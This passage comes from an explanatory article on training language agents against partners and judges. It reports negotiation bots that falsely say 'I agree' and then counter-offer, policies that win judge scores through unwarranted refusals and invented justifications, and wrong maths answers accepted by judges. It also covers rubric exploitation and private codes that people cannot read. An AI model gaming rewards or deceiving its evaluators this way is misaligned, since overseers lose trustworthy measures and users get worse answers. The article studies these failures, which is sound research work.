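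Semantic drift can happen even when the caption writer is frozen. The product-of-experts reranker sometimes used "tree" for the ground, as in "the tent is in the tree". A caption writer occasionally makes mistakes, and if the reranker keeps selecting the same mistake while the listener is also learning, it can become a convention between them.

### "Mike has a hat"

To isolate pragmatic drift, Lazaridou and colleagues replaced the machine-written captions with ones people had written for the target picture. The product-of-experts reranker chose among these, so every message was fluent and true. The researchers then used the reward to train more and more of the two models.

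| Parts that learned from the reward | Training partner | People | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reranker only | 0.88 | 0.92 | −0.04 |
| Reranker and the speaker's vision | 0.92 | 0.90 | +0.02 |
| Reranker and both models' vision | 0.96 | 0.88 | +0.08 |

(The listener's other parts were learning in all three cases.)

In one game the speaker sent "Mike has a hat". Mike had a hat in both pictures, so a person could only guess, but the trained listener picked the right one. The sentence had evidently gained an extra meaning for the two models. Lazaridou and colleagues suggest it might have stood for "Mike has a yellow hat", or even for a difference in pixel brightness. When both models can retrain their vision, they can learn to detect the same obscure feature and use any true sentence to signal it. In the loss decomposition, the co-adaptation term is small for the partner and large for a human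 reader.

The harm was modest. Two thirds of the widening in the gap came from the partner's improvement, and people's success fell only from 0.92 to 0.88. People still did better with these human-written captions than with the ordinary caption writer's. But the gap grew at each step as the pair gained more freedom to adapt.

### Retraining against a frozen listener

If the problem comes from the listener learning the speaker's habits, freezing the listener should help. Lazaridou and colleagues retrained four of their speakers with rewards from the earlier table's frozen listener, which had learned from human captions chosen to tell the two pictures apart.

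| Speaker | People, after training with a learning listener | People, after training with the frozen listener | Frozen listener's own score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned with a KL penalty | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| Reward and captions together (weight 0.1) | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.80 |
| Product-of-experts reranker (no caption term) | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Noisy-channel reranker | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.88 |

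Two speakers improved with people, one barely changed and one got slightly worse. If each figure is based on 400 independent answers, as in the first experiment, the two improvements are each a little under two standard errors, and the other two changes could easily be due to chance. The results weakly favour freezing the listener but are not conclusive. The speaker fine-tuned with a KL penalty still did slightly worse with people (0.75) than the one with no reward training (0.78).

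When the frozen listener was used only as an evaluator, its scores for two of these speakers matched the human scores exactly, at 0.71 for the multi-task speaker and 0.81 for the product-of-experts reranker. After the same kinds of speaker had trained against it, its scores were 0.12 and 0.07 higher than the human ones. The listener had not changed, so the speakers must have found messages that suited it better than they suited people.

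*Towards Developmentally Plausible Rewards* (2025) summarises this line of work as showing that a fixed listener "largely prevents semantic drift", but that a speaker can still exploit statistical anomalies in the listener's behaviour. That summary seems about right for the picture game.

### Small models, cartoons and what came later

Both experiments used models that are tiny by current standards. The translators in Lee and colleagues' game were single-layer networks with 256 hidden units. Lazaridou and colleagues' caption writer also had a single layer, and had a vocabulary of 2,685 words. Models this small produce poor English to begin with, so how fast and how far they collapsed is a poor guide to what a large model would do.

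The cartoons also leave out much of the difficulty of describing a real photograph. Lazaridou and colleagues chose them for their varied captions and clear links between words and objects. They warn that reranking depends on a caption writer whose proposals already suit the situation. A general-purpose language model might offer 20 sentences, none of them useful.

Later experiments with larger models and photographs had better results, but they all trained the speaker against a frozen listener, so they don't show how two large models would behave if they learned together.

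Dessì, Bevilacqua and colleagues (2023), in *Cross-Domain Image Captioning with Discriminative Finetuning*, rewarded a captioning model when CLIP, a frozen model that matches text with images, could use its caption to find the right photograph among 100. On a collection of web pictures, the trained captions moved well away from the human ones, and their BLEU score fell from 7.3 to 3.9. Yet people choosing among ten similar pictures picked the right one 47.6 per cent of the time with the trained captions, compared with 42.8 per cent with the human captions and 36.2 per cent with the model's original ones.

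Moving away from human wording was useful specialisation in that collection, because the human text came from web pages and much of it made little sense without the page around it. For one picture, the human text was "digital art selected for the #", while the trained model wrote "a boy in a pond with a lot of stars".

A large speaker model can learn to form private conventions that people follow. *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication* (Vaduguru, Hua and colleagues, 2025) trained a model with 12 billion parameters on games in which the same pictures come up repeatedly. The training preferred the shortest message that still led a simulated listener to the right picture. When the model then played with people, its messages about photographs became 41 per cent shorter over the course of a game, and the person's success went up. These conventions form while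 the person is playing, unlike "Mike has a hat" in the cartoon game, which formed during training before people saw it. The model starts with a full description and drops words as the game goes on, and the person learns the right answer after every turn.

Strange habits still appear at this scale. *Learning to Refer from Estimated Listener Gaze* (Wright and Suhr, 2026) describes training a model with 7 billion parameters to point out objects in photographs, with a KL penalty throughout. People found the right object 75.2 per cent of the time before training and 86.0 per cent after training on a simple reward for the listener's success. With rewards based on a model of where a listener would look, they found it up to 80.0 per cent of the time, and the messages were much shorter. The gains did not carry over cleanly to two other models trained with the same settings.

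In another of their reward schemes, the frozen listener made a new guess after each word, and the speaker earned a reward for every guess that landed closer to the target. The speaker began putting double spaces in its messages, 53 per cent of which contained them, and sometimes split a word in two. Wright and Suhr suspect that the extra spaces gave the listener extra chances to guess. A different machine listener, not used in the training, did better with this speaker than with the untrained model (52.1 against 45.7 per cent). People, who heard the messages read aloud by a speech synthesiser, did slightly worse (73.9 against 75.2).

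## What did negotiation bots and self-play dialogue agents do?

The picture and translation games rewarded both models for the same result, but a negotiation rewards them for different ones. The partner also decides whether to accept an offer, as well as how to interpret it. A policy can therefore learn to exploit how one particular partner bargains, even if its English stays good.

### Dividing books, hats and balls

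In *Deal or No Deal?* (2017), Lewis, Yarats and colleagues at Facebook and Georgia Tech paid pairs of online workers to divide five to seven books, hats and balls by typed chat. Each person had private point values for the items, totalling 10 for the whole collection, and no split could give both people all 10. At the end, each person separately entered the agreed split. If the entries didn't match, or the pair gave up, both got zero. People reached a deal in 80.1 per cent of the 5,808 dialogues collected and averaged 6.0 points.

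Small neural networks then learned to predict these dialogues word by word. The resulting agent wrote fluent English but gave in too easily, so Lewis and colleagues then trained it by reinforcement learning. It bargained with a copy of itself, and its reward was the points it won minus the average so far.

When both copies learned from these games, their English became garbled. Lewis's slides for a talk on the project, *Deal of No Deal?*, include messages such as "i can i i everything else" and "balls have zero to me to me", with "to me" repeated several more times. The researchers made two changes to prevent this. They froze the partner after it had learned from human dialogues, and they gave the learning agent one update on those dialogues after every four reinforcement updates. They didn't report testing the two changes separately, so it isn't clear how much each helped.

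The experiments also included a planning method called rollouts, which can be added to the supervised agent without changing its weights. Before each turn, the agent drafts ten possible messages, simulates five continuations of the conversation for each, and sends the message with the best average result.

### Better with the partner, worse with people

The agent's score comes first in each pair below, and a failed negotiation counts as zero.

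| Agent | Score with frozen partner | Score with people | Deals reached with people | Agent's score in those deals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 5.4 to 5.5 | 4.7 to 5.8 | 76.5% | 6.2 |
| Reinforcement-trained | 7.1 to 4.2 | 4.3 to 5.0 | 67.3% | 6.4 |
| Supervised, with rollouts | 7.3 to 5.1 | 5.2 to 5.4 | 72.1% | 7.1 |
| Reinforcement-trained, with rollouts | 8.3 to 4.2 | 4.6 to 4.2 | 57.2% | 8.0 |

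Reinforcement learning raised the agent's score by 1.7 points with the frozen partner and lowered it by 0.4 with people. The average score is the share of negotiations that end in a deal multiplied by the average score in those deals, so the drop with people can be split between the two. If people had kept agreeing 76.5 per cent of the time, the trained agent's 6.4 points per deal would have given it an average of 6.4 × 0.765, or about 4.9. Its slightly better terms therefore raised its score by about 0.2 points, and the lost deals lowered it by about 0.6.

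The frozen partner model tended to give in when the agent rephrased the same demand every turn, but people often preferred to walk away with nothing. In one chat from the slides, the agent sent "I will take the balls and hat" four times while the person asked whether it was reading their messages.

The agent that combined reinforcement learning with rollouts also exploited how its partner read the phrase "I agree". It sometimes opened a message with those words and then made a counter-offer, which human partners found frustrating. Lewis and colleagues suggest that this happened because "I agree" usually comes near the end of a human dialogue, when the other person rarely keeps bargaining. The models had learned to predict the same response even when the "I agree" was false.

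The paper says that its reinforcement-trained agents outperformed the supervised agent in negotiations with people. They did get better terms in completed deals and better margins against people. The plain reinforcement-trained agent finished 0.7 points behind people, compared with 1.1 for the supervised agent. But neither reinforcement-trained agent matched the supervised agent's overall average of 4.7 points. The best average with people, 5.2, came from adding rollouts to the supervised agent. The paper gives no margins of error for these averages, so the plain reinforcement-trained agent's 0.4-point loss may be partly chance, but there is no sign of the 1.7-point gain suggested by its score against the frozen partner.

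The agent's language changed much less than its results with people. Lewis and colleagues measured perplexity, a model's uncertainty about each word of a text. A perplexity of 5 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among five equally likely words. On human messages, perplexity rose from 5.47 before reinforcement learning to 5.86 after it. In a test of ranking the real human message among 2,083 candidates, the reinforcement-trained agent did very slightly better than the supervised one. The two anchors kept the agent's English close to human English, but they couldn't make the frozen partner react to stubbornness as a person would.

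### The "shut down" story

According to Fortune (2026), the researchers only adjusted the experiment that had produced the garbled dialogue, and then continued it. But in the summer of 2017, newspapers reported that they had shut the system down in alarm. Fortune cites a Telegraph headline, "Facebook shuts down robots after they invent their own language". Dhruv Batra, one of the researchers, called the coverage "clickbaity" at the time. He objected that changing an experiment's parameters is not the same as "shutting down AI" (Business Standard).

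Weeks before those headlines, the researchers had given their reasons in Pacific Standard's *Art(ificial Mastery) of the Deal*. Lewis, whom the magazine misnames Lee, said they wanted bots that could negotiate with people, and that two bots had no particular reason to keep using human language with each other. Batra added that practising against a simulated opponent helps only if it resembles the opponent you will face. The frozen partner didn't resemble people closely enough. This problem is more important than the garbled English, but it got much less attention.

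### Separating strategy from wording

One way to keep reinforcement learning from damaging an agent's sentences is to let it change only the strategy. *Decoupling Strategy and Generation in Negotiation Dialogues* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2018) describes an agent with three parts. Simple rules convert a message such as "How about 150?" into a code, propose(150). A neural network called the manager, the only part that reinforcement learning changes, reads the codes so far and picks the next one, perhaps counter(245). The last part finds a message that a person wrote in a similar situation and fills in the new price.

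He and colleagues compared this design with agents that learned to write word by word. The agents all trained against frozen partners. In the item-splitting game, the researchers left out the extra updates on human dialogues that Lewis and colleagues had used. People then played with each agent and rated how much it had behaved like a reasonable human, from 1 to 5.

| Agent in the item-splitting game | Rating | Score (agent to person) | Deals reached |
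|---|---|---|---|
| Another person | 4.6 | 5.5 to 5.3 | 78% |
| Word by word, supervised | 3.8 | 4.7 to 5.0 | 70% |
| Word by word, reinforcement-trained | 1.7 | 2.9 to 1.8 | 33% |
| Separate strategy, supervised | 3.2 | 5.2 to 5.0 | 67% |
| Separate strategy, reinforcement-trained | 2.8 | 3.3 to 2.3 | 38% |
| Separate strategy, supervised with hand-written rules | 4.2 | 5.2 to 5.2 | 72% |

(The reinforcement-trained agents in this table were the ones rewarded for their own points. Others learned to make fair deals or to keep the conversation going.)

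The word-by-word agent picked an offer and then repeated a sentence such as "i need the ball." In a second game, in which people haggled over goods from real Craigslist adverts, three sentences made up 81.6 per cent of what the agent wrote.

Separating strategy from wording kept the messages readable, but the agent still learned to insist on its offer, and its average score with people fell from 5.2 to 3.3. As in the Facebook experiment, this happened because the frozen partner often agreed after a few turns of insistence, while people got annoyed. The agent with hand-written rules did much better. When it couldn't reach agreement, it gave up an item that it estimated mattered less to it than to its partner.

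Some current systems take the separation further. In *Anchor-and-Resume Concession Under Dynamic Pricing for LLM-Augmented Freight Negotiation* (2026), fixed formulas determine every pricing decision and a language model handles only the wording. Because the strategy in such a system isn't learned, it can't overfit to a partner, but the system also can't discover a better one.

### Self-play with a large language model

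In *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games*, Liao, Tomlin and Klein (2024) returned to the item-splitting game with GPT-3.5, which is far larger than the 2017 models but now several generations old. Two copies of the model played 500 games. The researchers kept the dialogues with above-average rewards, trained the model to imitate them, and repeated the process up to ten times. Both players changed together, and the main experiments used no human dialogues in training.

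The researchers also varied the payoff. If a player wins $X$ points and the partner wins $Y$, the player's reward is

$$R=X+\lambda Y.$$

With $\lambda=0$, each player cares only about its own points, as in the original game. The payoff is mixed because the players compete for items but both lose if they fail to agree. With $\lambda=1$, they share a combined score and cooperate fully. With $\lambda=-1$, whatever one gains the other loses.

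| Payoff | Self-play score | Score with people | Deals in self-play after training | Deals with people after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed | 0.4 → 5.8 | 0.8 → 4.9 | 96.4% | 76.5% |
| Cooperative | 0.7 → 12.1 | 4.6 → 11.6 | 91.0% | 64.0% |
| Strictly competitive | always averages zero | not scored | rose with training | about 5% |

In the first two games, training a model against itself made it much better at playing with people, which was unexpected given the 2017 results. Most of the improvement came from learning to reach a valid deal. Before training, GPT-3.5 did so in only 6.8 per cent of games against itself. It often failed because it invented items or contradicted what it had just agreed to.

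The agents still showed signs of overfitting. In the mixed game, scores rose with further training both in self-play (a correlation of 0.44) and with people (0.29). When Liao and colleagues counted only games that ended in a deal, the correlation was 0.34 in self-play but −0.04 with people. With training, the copies got better terms from each other but not from people.

Models that could already play had less to gain. Liao and colleagues first trained one version on mixed-payoff games played by GPT-4, then started self-play. Between the second and third rounds, its score with people fell from 5.8 to 3.6, while its self-play score fell only from 5.8 to 5.6. A version that started from human dialogues went from 5.7 to 5.5 with people over the same rounds. The drop to 3.6 could be noise, because the study's 1,175 games with people were spread over many models. But it is also what drift would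 look like, and someone tracking only the self-play score would have missed it.

### Does the payoff change the drift?

In the strictly competitive game, the trained model developed a clear private convention. At the end of each game, a player is supposed to enter the items it will receive, but the model entered the items its opponent should receive.

Suppose two players agree that one will take three books and the other two hats. If each player enters the other's share instead of their own, the entries still add up to the whole collection and the game accepts the deal. But if a model that does this plays a person who follows the instructions, both claim the same items and both get zero. In early tests with people, roughly 95 per cent of games ended without a deal. The model also did not improve against GPT-4.

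Liao and colleagues point to a simpler cause than competition, which is that few games under this payoff ended in a valid deal. The next round of training therefore had few examples to imitate, and an odd habit in some of those could spread. They had also relaxed the filter to keep games with a reward of zero as long as the entries matched, which would favour any trick that made two copies' entries match. Competition may also have contributed, because talk is useless between perfectly rational opponents in such a game, so the payoff gives neither player a reason to preserve the meaning of words. The experiment can't separate the effect of competition from the other effects.

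Vocabulary size doesn't settle the question either. In Liao and colleagues' games, dialogues became shorter and less varied under the mixed payoff, but under the cooperative payoff they grew longer and their vocabulary held up or expanded. *CORE* (2025), which compares existing models in conversation, found instead that cooperation narrowed the range of words. A small vocabulary can also be clear to a person, and the inverted entries used ordinary numbers.

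Restricting communication changes agents' language more obviously. In *GlossoGen* (2026), agents built on GPT 5.4, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 had to complete a task under a limited message budget. They developed systematic codes that went beyond abbreviation and that most people would struggle to read. With a generous budget, the same models could do the task easily. Agents built on open-weight models kept writing messages that resembled English. The codes arose without training the models against one another, but they show how incentives can make ordinary English the worse choice.

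### Current models against frozen partners

Recent experiments mostly train one negotiator against a frozen language model. A program can calculate the reward exactly from the terms of the deal. But the frozen model helps determine those terms, so the negotiator can still overfit to that model.

In *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?*, Tabacof and Joglekar (2026) trained Gemma 4 models as sellers against two frozen GPT buyers, with a KL penalty throughout. They then tested the sellers against a newer GPT model and Claude Sonnet 5, neither of which was used in training. A seller scored between 0 and 1 for a deal, depending on its terms, and −0.3 for no deal.

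The smallest model, trained with unusually large weight updates, repeated much of what happened in 2017. Its average score rose by 0.050, but it gained 0.112 against the GPT buyer and lost 0.012 against Claude. It closed fewer deals than before training (87.6 per cent, down from 93.9), but on better terms. When it failed to reach a deal, it repeated one refusal to concede for all twelve of its turns. More than half its messages began with "I appreciate", and 91.6 per cent contained a stray fragment of the code it used to submit offers.

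The largest model, with 31 billion parameters, did not favour the GPT buyer. After training with moderately large updates, it scored almost the same against both buyers and 0.080 higher overall than before training. Overfitting to a frozen partner is therefore avoidable, at least when the outside evaluator is another language model. Tabacof and Joglekar trained each version only once, so they can't say how reliably a given setting produces either result.

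A partner that refuses bad offers can also teach restraint. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained a Qwen3 buyer with 30 billion parameters against a fixed seller built on the same model. If the buyer's budget is $B$, the seller's cost is $C$ and the price is $P$, the reward for a deal is

$$R=\frac{B-P}{|B-C|}.$$

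With a budget of \$50, a cost of \$30 and a price of \$35, the buyer gets \$15 of the \$20 between cost and budget, or 0.75. A program blocked any sale below cost, so the buyer couldn't profit when the seller mistakenly agreed to one.

The buyer first learned to open with very low offers, and for a while many negotiations ended in deadlock. Because no deal meant a reward of zero, it then learned to concede, and later to open low again while keeping the seller in the conversation. Stubbornness had earned reward with the partner in the Facebook experiment, but with this seller it led to deadlock often enough to change the buyer's behaviour.

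Most of the trained buyer's gain carried over to an unfamiliar seller, GPT-5.4. The buyer scored 0.77 with its usual seller and 0.41 with GPT-5.4, while the untrained buyer scored 0.01 and −0.27. Training therefore added about 0.75 with the usual seller and 0.68 with GPT-5.4, which suggests that the lower score with GPT-5.4 was mostly due to a tougher seller, not severe overfitting. However, the trained buyer closed only 75 per cent of deals with GPT-5.4, compared with 92 per cent with its usual seller, whereas a GPT-5.4 buyer closed about 91 per cent with either.

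Reinforcement learning can also make a negotiator less stubborn. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) first trained Qwen3 models to imitate synthetic negotiations, which roughly doubled the models' share of the gains from trade but made them close fewer deals. Reinforcement learning against a fixed, stronger model then made them close more deals again, but on worse terms. The researchers blame the reward, which didn't distinguish sensibly walking away from accepting a bad deal, and recommend training against more varied opponents.

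Tabacof and Joglekar tested their negotiators only with other models, as did Liu and colleagues, so nobody knows whether people would find the trained sellers and buyers as exasperating as the 2017 bots. Such a test is practical, since *PieArena* (2026) had business students negotiate with language models in exercises from their own courses, where a leading model did at least as well as the students.

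## What happens when a language model is trained against a frozen judge?

Unlike the frozen partner in the negotiation games, which replied to the policy, the judge in most chatbot training only returns a score. The policy's score from this judge usually keeps rising, while its score from an outside evaluator often rises for a while and then falls.

### The rise and fall

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured this curve. Asking people to grade a policy throughout its training would have cost too much, so a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters took their place. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and smaller "proxy" reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, learned to reproduce its choices. A policy then trained on one proxy's scores alone, and the gold model graded the results.

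The researchers optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other, best-of-$n$ sampling, leaves the policy's weights alone: the policy writes $n$ answers and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. Write $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and count the gold score from zero at the start. The curves that fitted best were

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}=d\,(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}=d\,(\alpha-\beta\ln d).$$

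Here $\alpha$ sets how much the gold score rises early on, and $\beta$ sets how quickly further optimisation reduces that gain. Both values depend on the method and the proxy.

The gold score peaks at $d=\alpha/(2\beta)$ for best-of-$n$ and $d=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$ for reinforcement learning. With invented values of $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.4$, the gold score under reinforcement learning peaks at 1.8, when the KL divergence is about 20. It is back to zero at a divergence of 148, and beyond that the policy is worse than it was before training. With a slightly better judge, for which $\beta=0.35$, the score peaks at 2.2 at a divergence of 41, so the policy can reach about twice the divergence before its gold score starts to fall.

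Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$, while $\alpha$ for reinforcement learning hardly changed. Gao and colleagues think $\beta$ mostly reflects answers unlike any in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy may keep rewarding length after it stops helping. Random error alone can't explain the fall, since harder selection still helps in the simple case where errors are independent and normally distributed.

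The researchers chose the best-of-$n$ formula using values of $n$ up to 1,000, and it accurately predicted the results up to 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula is less reliable, since it implies an infinitely steep gain at the start. Proxies trained on more data also held up better, although *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that Gao and colleagues found no explicit law for this. The paper adds that later work found a similar rise and fall in methods that train directly on preferences, without a reward model.

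Two other results were less expected. The gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence for a policy with 6 billion parameters as for one with 1.2 billion, so the larger policy did not exploit the proxy sooner. A KL penalty worked like stopping early, because the gold score at any given divergence was about the same with or without the penalty. Gao and colleagues caution that the result about the penalty may depend on their training settings.

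They also warned that their policies were too weak to manipulate a judge, and that the curves might no longer hold once policies could, which has since happened.

### Larger judges

Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment with newer models in their study of reasoning judges. Their gold judge, OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, scored about 164,000 answers on a scale from 0 to 9. Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters learned to predict those scores and then served as the judges in training. Three policies (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen3 4B) trained against them for up to 1,200 steps, and the gold judge graded the policies' answers to 1,000 unseen prompts.

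The first judges gave a score without writing out any reasoning. Most of the policies eventually got the maximum score of 9 from their training judge, but by the gold judge's scores, all of them ended in severe reward hacking. A larger training judge generally led to a higher peak in the gold judge's score and a later decline, but even the 14-billion-parameter judge didn't prevent the decline.

Liu and colleagues then tried a KL penalty, using the 14-billion-parameter judge and the Llama policy. The policy showed similar reward hacking at all four weights they tested (0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1). The result applies only to these weights, because a heavy enough penalty would stop a policy from changing at all. It also covers only one pairing of judge and policy, but it agrees with what Gao and colleagues found.

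A gold judge can also be wrong, so mathematics problems with known answers are a useful check. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained small Qwen2.5 policies on school mathematics problems. The judges saw each problem and the proposed solution, but not the correct answer. The table shows the 1.5-billion-parameter policy's results on 200 held-out problems before and after 150 training steps.

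| Source of reward | Answers the judge accepts | Answers that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 78% → 99% | 61% → 43% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 65% → 93% | 61% → 44% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 69% → 90% | 61% → 59% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 66% → 78% | 61% → 61% |
| Correct answers | no judge | 61% → 65% |

Every judge came to accept more answers, but the policy didn't solve detectably more problems with any of them. Training on the correct answers raised the share it solved by about 5 points on a larger test. There was hardly any real early improvement for the judges' errors to undo. An even smaller policy, trained against a judge with 1 billion parameters, fell from 33 per cent correct to 2 per cent while the judge accepted every answer.

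The wrong answers were mostly fluent. In one problem, three children draw 5, 8 and 28 pictures. The policy worked out all three numbers correctly but added them up to 31 instead of 41, and the 7-billion-parameter judge accepted the solution.

A judge's size is only a rough guide to how well it will hold up. Wang compared three judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters from different developers, setting each judge's pass mark so that it initially accepted 80 per cent of correct answers. The share of the smallest policy's wrong answers that the judge accepted rose from 16 to 47 per cent for Qwen, from 28 to 76 per cent for Llama, and from 27 to 89 per cent for OLMo.

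### Judges that reason before scoring

Liu and colleagues also trained judges that write out their reasoning before giving a score. They first trained these judges to imitate the gold judge's reasoning (distillation), then used reinforcement learning with a reward that depended on how close the judges' scores came to the gold judge's.

Training against distilled judges with 4 or 8 billion parameters seemed to work, because the policies' gold scores rose along with their training scores. The gains were slow for the first 700 to 1,000 steps, then suddenly became much faster.

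The researchers read 100 of the Llama policy's answers and found that this happened because the policy had learned to consistently mislead the judge with the unwarranted refusals and invented justifications described earlier. The judge's instructions already included a warning about answers crafted to win a high score. Liu and colleagues rewrote the instructions several times to target this trick, but it still misled the gold judge.

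GPT-4.1, a judge from outside the experiment, also rated the Llama policy highly on creative writing. It was the judge for Arena-Hard, a public benchmark that compares each answer with one from a baseline model. The policy scored 89.6 per cent on the creative-writing questions, ahead of Gemini 2.5 (85.2) and just behind OpenAI's o3 (92.4), both far more capable models. It scored only 39.1 per cent on a set of harder technical questions.

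Another version of the policy nearly closed that gap. Its judge compared the policy's answers to the same prompt in pairs, and each answer's reward was the share of comparisons it won. It scored 90.8 per cent on creative writing and 86.2 per cent on the harder questions, where o3 scored 86.8. It also relied on misleading text, some of which GPT-4.1 mistook for the user's requirements.

The gold judge and GPT-4.1 shared the training judge's blind spots, so their high scores did not prove that the 8-billion-parameter model wrote well. The gold scores and benchmark results alone would have suggested that it had become one of the best writers available.

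Distillation probably made this worse. A judge that learns to reason like the gold judge may also pick up its blind spots, so whatever fools one will tend to fool the other. Two comparisons fit this explanation. When the reasoning judges learned only from the gold judge's scores, without distillation, policies fooled the training judge but not the gold judge. And when an ordinary Qwen3 4B model served as the reasoning judge without extra training, the gold score rose only slightly. But GPT-4.1 played no part in training the judges, so different models must share some of the weakness.

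Zhou (2026, *More Convincing, Not More Correct*) found the same thing with checkable answers. Zhou trained Qwen3 policies on their own verdicts about their solutions to mathematics problems, with their written reasoning suppressed. The share of solutions that passed rose from 72 to 94 per cent, while the share that were correct stayed at 20 per cent. Llama and Gemma models also accepted many of the wrong solutions. Even when a solution had to satisfy judges from all three families, 55 per cent of these errors passed, which casts doubt on panels of judges as a remedy.

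### Agreement before training

Developers usually choose a judge by testing how well it agrees with people, or with a stronger model, on a fixed set of answers. Liu and colleagues measured agreement with the gold judge on a scale from 0 (chance) to 100 (perfect), but the scores were a poor guide to what happened in training.

| Judge | Agreement | Gold scores of the policies it trained |
|---|---|---|
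| 14B, no reasoning | 87.82 | rose, then fell |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics from the gold judge | 89.72 | similar reward hacking |
| 8B, reasoning learned without distillation | 85.99 | similar reward hacking |
| 8B, distilled, medium-length reasoning | 85.99 | mixed, lower on average than with long reasoning |
| 4B, distilled, long reasoning | 85.94 | high, through misleading answers |
| 8B, distilled, long reasoning | 89.34 | high |

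Three of these judges had nearly the same agreement with the gold judge, about 86, but the policies trained against them turned out quite differently. The judge with rubrics had the highest agreement in the table, yet policies trained against it still hacked the reward. The Llama policy's high gold score wasn't a good outcome either, given how the policy got it.

*R-Align* (2026) describes a similar mismatch. Two judges, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, scored similarly on three standard reward-model tests, and each was then used to train its own copy of the same Qwen3 8B policy. The training reward rose steadily in both runs. The policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on tests of general knowledge, science, code and instruction-following, while the policy trained with RRM-32B collapsed. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) cites three earlier studies in which more accurate reward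 models did not necessarily produce better language models.

The answers that a judge overrates most may be too rare to show up in a fixed test, as in the example of flattering nonsense. Predicting which of the judge's errors a policy will learn to exploit would be more useful, and Lyu and colleagues tried to do this.

A fixed test can still rule out a bad judge. Among Wang's pairings of judge and policy, judges that were better at telling right answers from wrong ones before training were generally fooled less by the end (rank correlation −0.69 across twelve pairings). The agreement scores in the table above are all fairly close together, and this kind of test can't distinguish between judges that are already good.

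### Errors in grading and gaps in the rubric

The specific points in a rubric should make a judge harder to fool. Mahmoud and colleagues at Scale AI studied two ways this can fail. The judge may give credit for a point that the answer doesn't meet, or it may apply the rubric correctly when the rubric leaves out something important.

The researchers trained their main policy, Qwen2.5 7B, on medical and science questions with either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a strong one (gpt-oss-120b). Every 25 steps, they calculated what share of the points the judge had newly begun to credit, by weight, was rejected by all three models on the outside panel. If an answer gains credit for points worth 3, 2 and 5, and the whole panel rejects only the one worth 5, this "exploitation rate" is 5/10, or 50 per cent.

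| Training judge | Medical questions | Science questions |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 39% → 65% | 63% → 75% |
| Strong | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

By the end of training, the panel judged about two thirds of what the policy was newly learning from the weak judge on medical questions to be worthless. The rate also rose by about 25 points for policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters, so using a larger policy didn't help. All the main runs included a small KL penalty.

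The two judges made the same kinds of mistake, but the weak one made about seven times as many. In roughly a third of the mistakes, the judge gave full credit to an answer that met only part of a requirement. In roughly another third, it credited something the answer had only implied. In most of the rest, the answer was on the right topic but didn't make the required point.

On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark with rubrics written by doctors, the score of the policy trained against the weak judge rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450, losing about a fifth of its gain. The policy trained against the strong judge reached 0.319 and stayed close to that.

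The weak judge's scores were no use for deciding when to stop training, because they peaked at or near the end of each run. Mahmoud and colleagues got a better signal from the policy itself. They had it generate answers with the rubric in view, then measured how much less probable the same answers were without the rubric. In all four main runs, this difference was smallest within 100 steps of the point where the panel's scores peaked.

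Gaps in the rubric caused problems even with the strong judge. On medical questions, the panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8 per cent of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4 per cent when it did not. The panel's ratings without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7, show how the policy's answers had changed.

| Quality | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
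| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The rubrics' weighting is a likely explanation. About 90 per cent of the weight went to things an answer should contain, such as three symptoms or advice to see a doctor, and less than 9 per cent went to avoiding errors and other faults. A rubric writer can easily list what a good answer includes, but not every way an answer might be wrong or padded. The policy's answers grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800, and they contained more claims overall, including more false ones.

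The drop in quality may look larger than it was. When grading without a rubric, the panel was instructed to count false claims and to prefer a short accurate answer to a long one with several mistakes. This standard is sensible, but it penalises what the training had encouraged. On HealthBench questions, the overall rating fell much less, from 4.64 to 4.41. The graders were also all language models, and each configuration had only one training run.

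A better judge still helped with this second problem. The strong judge cut the fall in overall quality by more than half on medical questions and by about four fifths on science questions, compared with the weak judge. But the panel liked the original model best on both sets of questions.

### Two cases from ChatGPT

OpenAI has published accounts of two unwanted habits in models it had released to the public, both of which it traced at least partly to reward signals. Both cases show what happens when a flawed reward gets through a company's checks, though neither is clearly a case of one model training another.

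The first is ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins. OpenAI found that its use of "goblin" had risen by 175 per cent after the launch of GPT-5.1. The "Nerdy" personality accounted for only 2.5 per cent of responses but 66.7 per cent of the mentions, or nearly 80 times as many per response as in other conversations. During training, the habit grew at almost the same relative rate whether or not the model was told to be nerdy.

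Once the habit existed, it could spread without the original reward. Developers often reuse a model's answers as examples for later training, and OpenAI found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the examples for GPT-5.5. The company removed the reward signal and filtered the training data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. OpenAI therefore had to add an instruction to its coding product to stop the model from mentioning the creatures.

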